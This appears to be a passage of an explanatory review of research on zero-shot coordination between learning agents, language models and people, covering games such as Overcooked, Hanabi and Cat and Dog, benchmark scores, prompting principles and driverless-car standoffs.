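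Blocking something essential, like the place where cooks pick up plates, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much blocking a state would lower the achievable score. It chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV), where ΔV is the estimated drop, and raises β from 0 to 1 during training. At first it may block almost any state, and later it mostly avoids blocking the important ones. The agent plays the ordinary game, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, and never learns which state its partner is avoiding.

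In one test, four agents start at the centre of a grid and earn the most when each stands on a different goal. They can divide the four goals in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with the partners they had trained with and 77 in cross-play. Agents trained with blocked partners scored 982 with their training partners and 957 in cross-play. The best of the other methods scored 236 in cross-play.

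The gains in Overcooked were smaller but still large in some kitchens. These are cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Best other method | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the practice with copies. State blocking also had the highest average score with partners trained by other methods, a test closer to meeting a stranger. But Kang and colleagues tuned two settings of their own method separately for each kitchen, which may account for some of its lead.

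### Working out what kind of partner one has

An agent that trains with many partners may learn one compromise strategy for all of them instead of learning to tell them apart. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains 1 point for a right guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to guess. He then sees the number.

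If every code is equally likely and Bob learns nothing during the game, a guess scores 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5 on average, so he should always decline and score 0. But if he declines the first time he sees each letter and remembers what it meant, he averages about 12 points with any Alice who keeps to her code. A single agent could in principle learn to play this way, but in Ni and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained on the whole pool settled into a fixed compromise as the pool grew.

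Their alternative is to divide the work:

1. Train a pool of partners with randomly varied preferences.
2. Group partners that score well with each other, on the assumption that they have similar habits.
3. Train one specialist agent for each group.
4. Train one network per group to predict what a partner from that group will do next, such as fetching an onion, and one general network on all the groups.
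5. During play, find the group whose predictions best match those of the general network, and let that group's specialist act.

The agent starts with a random specialist and can switch at every step. Ni and colleagues tested it in seven Overcooked kitchens with simulated partners it hadn't trained with. It matched or beat a single agent trained on the whole pool in six of the seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In Counter Circuit, both kinds of agent improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the agent with specialists improved more.

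This approach works best with a partner who has one of the known habits and keeps it. A long record of the partner's behaviour makes it easier to identify the partner's group, but it also makes the agent slower to notice a change in behaviour. People often change, because they are trying to adapt to the agent.

### When the partner is out of sight

Inferring a partner's habits is harder when the partner keeps leaving the agent's view. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this case. In their main test, a cooking game called Burrito, each agent sees only a seven-by-seven window around itself.

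They changed the training in two ways. A program that generates practice partners learned from what both agents could see, so it could distinguish habits that look the same to one agent alone. The agent also learned to estimate where its hidden partner was and what the partner would do next, based on what it had seen.

The evaluation partners had preferences, such as a liking or dislike for washing plates. In the most open kitchen, the agent scored 249 and the best other method scored 166. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they scored 126 and 77. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass things to each other, they scored 25 and 24, a difference far smaller than the margins of error.

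In the open kitchen, the score was 163 with neither change, 182 with only the better practice partners, 183 with only the estimates and 249 with both. When Yang and colleagues cut off the estimates during play, the agent's score fell most with the partners it saw least often. To learn these estimates, the agent must be told during training where its partner really was. A simulator can supply this information, but it may be hard to obtain in the real world.

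### Tests with people

In the state-blocking study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute rounds of Overcooked, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens, without knowing which kind they were playing with. Kang and colleagues' agent scored highest in all five kitchens. It also collided with people least often per delivery, and people rated it highest for coordination. Pairs that included a person generally scored lower than pairs of programs, which the researchers attributed to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

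Yang and colleagues had 66 people play Burrito with three agents in random order. People scored highest with the agent that estimates its partner's position, ranked it first most often for ease of cooperation, and preferred it in all six survey categories.

Both results are encouraging, since neither agent had trained with people. But in each study, the researchers compared their new method with alternatives they had set up themselves. A good score may also be partly due to the person, who can adapt to a clumsy agent.

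### Which conventions do people bring?

In a kitchen, partners' habits mostly show in where they walk, but in Hanabi they lie in what a hint means, which is harder to see. Fukushima and Puphal look for these habits by measuring the convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than the literal content of the hints predicts. Suppose five plays have failure chances of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%. The average is 40%, so two are expected to fail. If only one does, the failure rate is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points. Fukushima and Puphal read such a gap as a sign of conventions, though it can also arise because a helpful partner tends to hint at playable cards.

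In the situations that both people and off-belief agents encountered, people's play was not clearly closer to that of agents at the fifth level of training than at the second. People's large advantage with hints about a different card seems to come mostly from a convention called the finesse. In 193 cases, people played a card they had received no hint about just after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did.

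People do this even with near-strangers. Pairs who appeared together only once in the data, and hardly ever with anyone else, still had a gap of 22 points, compared with 26 for all pairs. They had probably learned the same published system before they met. A second collection of games from the same online community had almost the same pattern, but people who play at home may have quite different habits.

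An agent can do worse by reading too much into a hint. A level-5 agent treated a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, even when its partner was a level-1 agent, which gives hints without relying on such conventions. Those plays failed 13% of the time, compared with about 1% when the level-5 agent played with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level-1 agents score together. Agents from levels 2 to 5 played much better with each other.

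### Do imitations of people keep these conventions?

Fukushima and Puphal wanted to see what is lost when programs that imitate people stand in for real players. They trained one imitation on 1,700 human games and another, in the same way, on games between level-5 agents. Neither could play with a copy of itself, and the imitation of people scored 0 in every game. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each imitation with a level-5 agent and measured only the imitation's own plays.

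The agent that imitated people had learned the most common convention, playing a card as soon as the partner hints at its colour. Its gap was 60 points when the card was the newest in the hand, about the same as for level-5 agents. But it had lost the conventions that set people apart.

| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has just given a colour hint about a different card | +61 | −6 |
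| Partner has just given a number hint about a different card | +41 | −8 |
| Player plays the newest card without any hint about it | +49 | −32 |

A negative gap means that plays failed more often than the literal content predicted. When the imitation played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time, although there were few such plays. The imitation had learned that people sometimes play such a card, but not which situations they do it in.

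The imitation of level-5 agents kept most of their pattern, so the training method was not the whole problem. The rarity of the situations in the table is a likelier explanation, since each makes up only about 1% of the plays in the human training games. More data might help. Fukushima and Puphal didn't test the imitations in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, which learned from almost 148,000 games and had further training.

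### Does success with generated partners carry over to real ones?

The evidence that preparing for many possible partners makes an agent robust is stronger for Overcooked than for Hanabi. In Overcooked, the agent trained with blocked partners scored highest with other programs, imitations of people and real people. Partners in the kitchen can see what the other is doing, and they usually lose only a few seconds to a misunderstanding. In Hanabi, players can lose a life by misreading a hint. The best Other-Play agents averaged about 22 points with each other in cross-play, but one of them averaged about 16 with members of a board game club.

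Even a varied pool of partners covers only the habits that its designers' method produces. The worst-case agent in Overcooked lost most of its guaranteed score with new partners generated by the same procedure as the old ones, and real partners would probably differ more. Testing with imitations of real partners doesn't fully solve this, because they can leave out the rare conventions that an agent most needs to prepare for. An agent that misunderstands the finesse could score well with an imitation of Hanabi players and still fail with the real players.

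## Can language models coordinate with partners they share no convention with?

The learning agents described so far practised each game many times before being tested. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play from a written description of the rules without practice. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the same things may stand out to it as to people and other models. This could give it focal points that other learning programs lack, but it could also lead the model to treat its own habit as a shared convention.

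The question already matters in practice. Hayler and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor, where agents built on different companies' models work on the same code.

### Do models agree on what stands out?

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 14 questions from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. The questions came from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which people chose from short lists. Depending on the task, a model had to pick an option freely, guess what another model would pick, or match another model. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

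The table gives the normalised coordination index, where random picking would score 1. The Llama column pools three large models from Meta, and the Qwen column pools two from Alibaba.

| Questions | Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
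| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched about as well as people or better, but most of their agreement was already there without an instruction to match. When people in Nottingham tried to coordinate, their index rose from 1.20 to 2.18, while Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50. The models seem to agree mainly because they have similar default answers, and they gain little from taking a partner into account.

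Models' habits differ more between families than within them. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models still matched as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham ones.

Three Nottingham questions caused the most trouble:

- Asked to choose among five times of the week, people chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
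- Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to take whichever came first on the list. Some explained that another model would probably do the same, which works only if both see the same list.
- Given a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people overwhelmingly chose money and reached an index of 4.33, out of a maximum of 5. The models reached 2.71, and their most common answer was chocolate.

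On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list. People mostly chose 2000.

### Can a better prompt fix this?

Aharon and colleagues tried adding advice to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), and that it should choose as a person from that city would. This "culture" prompt raised Qwen's matching index from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. With this prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week.

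Another version recommended choosing something entirely different from the other options. On the list of American states and one Canadian province, nearly all the models then chose Ontario, and their index rose to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. However, the people had coordinated on Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would usually have failed to match them. On the list of prizes, the same advice led the models to choose "win nothing".

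A high index among models therefore doesn't show that they can coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model. The table shows how far the mixed group's index fell below that of people alone when the task was to match.

| Prompt | Shortfall in Amsterdam | Shortfall in Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.54 | 0.87 |
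| Choose something different | none | 1.04 |
| Choose as a local person would | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The culture prompt narrowed the gap in both cities but did not eliminate it. These figures understate or overstate the problem for a person paired with a model, because the mixed group also includes pairs of people and pairs of models.

Aharon and colleagues also found no clear gain from more reasoning when they compared GPT-oss's low, medium and high reasoning settings. The longer explanations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. With the culture prompt and the high setting, the model often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. Most Nottingham residents had chosen 2000, though they might have known about the win.

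The models did better in a game that resembles the earlier experiments on dividing discs. Two players assign each disc on a board to one of them. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices by students. Together, the model and student earned about 61 points over ten boards, compared with 51 for two students. The model played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player, which earned 66 with the same students. With no advice in the prompt, the student's own score averaged 32 points with the 120-billion-parameter model and 19 with the 20-billion-parameter version.

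Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where missing hikers had been found, using maps of 65 real incidents. Prompts about conspicuous features of the terrain cut the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up near such a feature, the best prompt cut it by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. This tests whether a model can predict what draws people's attention more than it tests coordination, since a lost hiker may not be trying to be predictable.

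### Do models notice when no code is shared?

Every option on these lists had the same payoff, and the models had to choose one. Hayler and colleagues tested a different ability, recognising when a player should not rely on a hunch. Besides Cat and Dog, their nine main games included one in which two agents must pass through a narrow tunnel in opposite directions, some in which players can work out a code over ten rounds, and a tiny version of Hanabi.

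The study used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and the game so far, then chooses its next move. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that specifies how both players should act. Both kinds were told that they would play with independently made partners and to do well with them.

In one game of Cat and Dog between text agents, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini recognised that neither lamp code was inherently better and that removing the wall would give a sure 5. It still turned the lamp on to signal a cat, reasoning that "on" is an action and goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit lamp is a warning and so naturally means a dog. It guessed "dog", and they lost 10.

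The code agents' scores show how common such clashes were. Each model wrote six programs. The first column of scores comes from one program playing both roles, the second from pairing programs by the same model, and the third from pairing programs by different models.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
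| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

Removing the wall would have earned 5 in every column. The programs relied on the lamp instead, as agents do after ordinary self-play. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each almost always wrote the same code from one run to the next, but this didn't help them coordinate with other models. The middle column covers only three pairs per model, so its lower figures are rough.

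Text agents did somewhat better. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 with a copy of itself, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. In a later round, four models played in every combination and averaged about 3.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor of the model that had relied on the lamp, scored exactly 5 in all 20 games as Alice, so it must have removed the wall each time.

Some text agents used the lamp in a way that could not work with any partner. When Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the lamp on whether the animal was a cat or a dog. Bob then learns nothing from the lamp, and guessing earns 0 on average. Hayler and colleagues think the visible penalty of 5 for removing the wall deterred the models, which then rationalized that some code was natural.

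### Why good matchers can fail at Cat and Dog

The two sets of results are consistent, though they may look contradictory. When all the options on a list have the same payoff and there is no safe alternative, a player loses nothing by following a hunch. If the partner has the same hunch, they match, and if not, they do no worse than they might have by picking at random. A model can do well at this without estimating how likely its partner is to agree.

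In Cat and Dog, following a hunch means giving up a sure 5, so Alice should use the lamp only if she is more than 75% confident that Bob shares her code. On a list of five options, even Llama's index of 2.5 means that two answers agree only half the time. This is far above the 20% expected by chance, but would be much too low to justify using the lamp.

The same habits can therefore produce good scores in one test and bad scores in the other. In Cat and Dog, the models often lacked a reasonable estimate of how widely others shared their habits. Hayler and colleagues caution that their results don't separate poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that the players have no shared code.

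### Changing the words, or the description of the partner

A sensible player's choice in Cat and Dog should not depend on how the lamp is described, unless the description suggests a code that both players will recognise. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the rules into German also changed the models' choices. Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice, although the payoffs were the same.

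Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and now turned the lamp on for either animal. The two smaller models had removed the wall in over 95% of cases, but after being told, they did so only about half the time when the animal was a dog. The information could have been useful, since Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, coordinated well with itself by always using the same code.

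A later experiment found that models benefited more from knowing that their partner was a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models one-round games with two to ten actions and no communication, and told each model that the other player ran on the same model. They scored the results so that 1 was the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

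Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The scores of eleven smaller open-weight models varied much more. Many did well when the players had to make the same choice, as in a stag hunt, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to make different choices.

These games were easier for copies than Cat and Dog in one respect, because two copies looking at the same payoff table face much the same question and are likely to give the same answer. In Cat and Dog, Alice and Bob face different questions, since one has to choose a signal and the other has to interpret it. A model may answer these questions inconsistently even if it knows its partner is a copy.

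The benchmark of 0 is also easy to reach, because players in the worst such equilibrium of a coordination game often choose at random. The benefit did not extend to teams. When four to six of the smaller models played in two teams with three actions each, most scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini or GPT-5.6 in teams because of the cost.

### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

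In Cat and Dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think nearly always removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess from the lamp as Bob. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did neither, although it has about a trillion parameters and is much stronger at mathematics and programming.

GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.9 at the highest. Hayler and colleagues found that the additional reasoning made it more likely to invent a convention and assume that its partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend as reasoning increased.

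The newest models tested moved in the other direction. The table shows how often each model removed the wall when playing Alice. In almost all other cases, they used the lamp.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it in about three quarters of cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol, even at its highest setting, removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will recognise a missing convention because it is generally capable or reasons for longer.

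### When words help and when they get in the way

Relying on the labels of actions can be the right choice. In one version of the tiny Hanabi game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by taking action A or C. Either way of matching actions to cards can earn 10, while action B safely earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method such as off-belief learning, which ignores alphabetical order, would have chosen B and earned 8.

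The original version of the game has slightly different payoffs, and only the reverse of alphabetical order, A for card 2 and C for card 1, can always earn 10. Some programs used that code, but others kept to alphabetical order, which was also a sensible plan. When programs by different models played together, they averaged only 6.5, less than the safe action would have earned, because they did not agree on which plan to follow.

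A lever game isolates this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a different lever has a big red arrow beside it. Players could coordinate on either. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the lever that paid most, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs. Each rule gives a clear answer, but two players need to use the same one, as with the English players who had to decide between Calais and Paris.

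Programs that match things by their order can still disagree about the order. In Cat and Dog, "cat" comes before "dog", but programs disagreed on how to order the lamp's positions. Some put "on" before "off", which is not alphabetical, so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit lamp meant a dog. Describing the game in German would also reverse the code, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

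In another game, the players had to match a square and a circle to a blue lever and a red one. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both pairs alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the rules, so the square meant blue. Each model gave reasons why an independent partner was likely to arrive at the same code.

Text agents were better than code agents at using meaning as people do. In a game called Hint-Guess, one player shows a card to tell the other player which of that player's cards is the target. Each card has a number and a letter, so an obvious hint for the target 1B is another 1B. A less obvious hint is a card that resembles nothing else, which can point to the target that is left over. Text agents did about as well as people, who succeed 75% of the time, and used the same kinds of hint. Code agents mostly sorted the cards and matched them by position, which another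 program was unlikely to do in the same way.

Even text agents sometimes invented a code where none was needed. In one game, Grok showed 1B to mean 1B, but GPT-5.4 devised an elaborate code in which the hint had to mean something else, and chose 1A.

A model can also apply a real human convention to a partner who isn't using it. Experienced human Hanabi players avoid hinting at useless cards. In a small Hanabi game with nine points and only one life, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at two cards, one of which was already useless. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following the convention, played the useless card and ended the game with a score of 0.

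Reading the rules gives models one advantage over programs that learn by trial and error. In another game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice can see which one it will release, and she may jump. Bob sees whether she jumps before deciding whether to pull the lever. If she jumps only when there is a trampoline, Bob can infer that it is safe to pull. Standard learning programs usually get stuck on never jumping and never pulling, because changing one player's behaviour at a time makes the result worse. Language models considered both players' behaviour together and reliably found the plan in which Alice jumps to signal that pulling is safe.

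### Taking different roles

Two models can write programs that both make one agent wait but differ on which one. In the narrow tunnel, the middle section has room for only one agent. A program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the agent heading right wait, while one by GPT-5.2 let that agent go first. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both agents wait. If the programs are swapped, both agents enter and block each other.

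*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that requires both abilities. Two copies of a model have to collect eight balls in ten steps, without communicating. In one version, a ball counts only if exactly one copy chooses it, and in the other only if both do. With the model's randomness turned off, the copies kept choosing the same ball and never finished the first version. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names did not determine which balls each should take.

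Randomness sometimes led the copies to choose different balls, but it also did so when they needed to choose the same one. Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice helped them choose different balls but made it harder to choose the same one. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the copies needed the same ball, where they could succeed without predicting, and only about 30% accurate when they needed different balls.

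Yuan and colleagues have both agents follow a shared reasoning procedure. Each agent first decides whether a target needs both of them or only one. It then plans a division of the work for the whole team and does the part that goes with its role. For example, both agents might plan for the Leader to work from the left and the Follower from the right. Across all the tests of this kind, agents succeeded 99.6% of the time with this procedure, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict their partner.

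The agents still need public roles and a prior agreement to use the procedure. They must also reach the same division, which is easier for agents that reason alike. Yuan and colleagues note that agents that reason differently can produce different plans, although they may be able to correct this over several steps.

### Written principles for coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose a more general agreement based on what they call a coordination-friendly definition. Developers would give all their models this same short text about coordination, which would not mention any particular game. The proposal extends the idea of a shared training rule to models that take instructions in words.

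The hand-written version tells a model to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The model should check whether a different code would have worked equally well and whether the players' roles could be swapped. The first check closely resembles Lewis's fifth condition for a convention.

In Cat and Dog, this was enough for four text agents, in all sixteen combinations, to remove the wall every time and earn 5. The average for programs written by different models also rose, from −0.5 to 4.5. Showing the text agents examples of good coordination in three other games was less reliable.

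The results in other games were mixed. The next table gives average scores for text agents playing with copies of themselves.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds with the same signals | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
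| Fragile bridge | −150 | −16 | −13 | −14 |

The second row shows how excessive caution lowers the score when players repeat a version of Cat and Dog ten times. Bob can decline in the first round, see what Alice's signal meant, and guess correctly from then on, for a total of 90.5. With the written principle, the agents instead spent points to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. They kept treating the code as arbitrary when earlier rounds could have established its meaning. Off-belief learning would have the same problem. Hayler and colleagues still prefer this fault to overconfidence, which can lead to very large losses. But Grok had failed badly in only 4% of these games without the principle, so it gave up almost half its score to avoid a small risk.

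The fragile bridge collapses, with a penalty of 1,000, if both agents stay on it too long. The principle stopped the bridge's occasional collapses with Grok, but the agents more often waited for each other. Among code agents, the principle also discouraged the shared alphabetical code that had worked in the second version of tiny Hanabi, and the average for programs by different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

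Hayler and colleagues then ran an automated search for a better text. The search began with five short principles and used GPT-5.4 to add, remove or reword lines over 20 rounds. It kept changes that helped separately written programs score well together in Cat and Dog and on the bridge. The resulting text is about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and warns against actions that depend on a single unstated interpretation.

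This text improved Grok's overall results as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, although the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved results when programs written by different models played together, but generally not when the same model had written both programs. Neither text helped in the small Hanabi game.

The machine-found wording seems better suited to strangers, because it prompts the model to consider how a partner might interpret an action and does not rule out every convention. It could in principle allow a code that earlier rounds have made clear. But each text works only if the other developers adopt it too, and a search over two games can hardly cover all the ways that coordination fails.

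### Evidence from the road

Self-driving cars already face this problem, and a policy that works well with one kind of partner can fail with another. Hayler and colleagues give the example of two Waymo cars stuck at a narrow passage. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but when both cars yield, neither moves.

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a November 2026 incident in which a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla stuck in a standoff between two Waymos. The Waymo broke an existing traffic convention, and the cars then had trouble recovering because they shared no rule for who should move.

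Such situations may become more common as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. These individual incidents don't show how often driverless cars fail to coordinate, and they are weak evidence about language models, since the cars may use quite different software. But they show that a standoff like the one in the narrow tunnel can happen outside a test, even between two cars from the same company.
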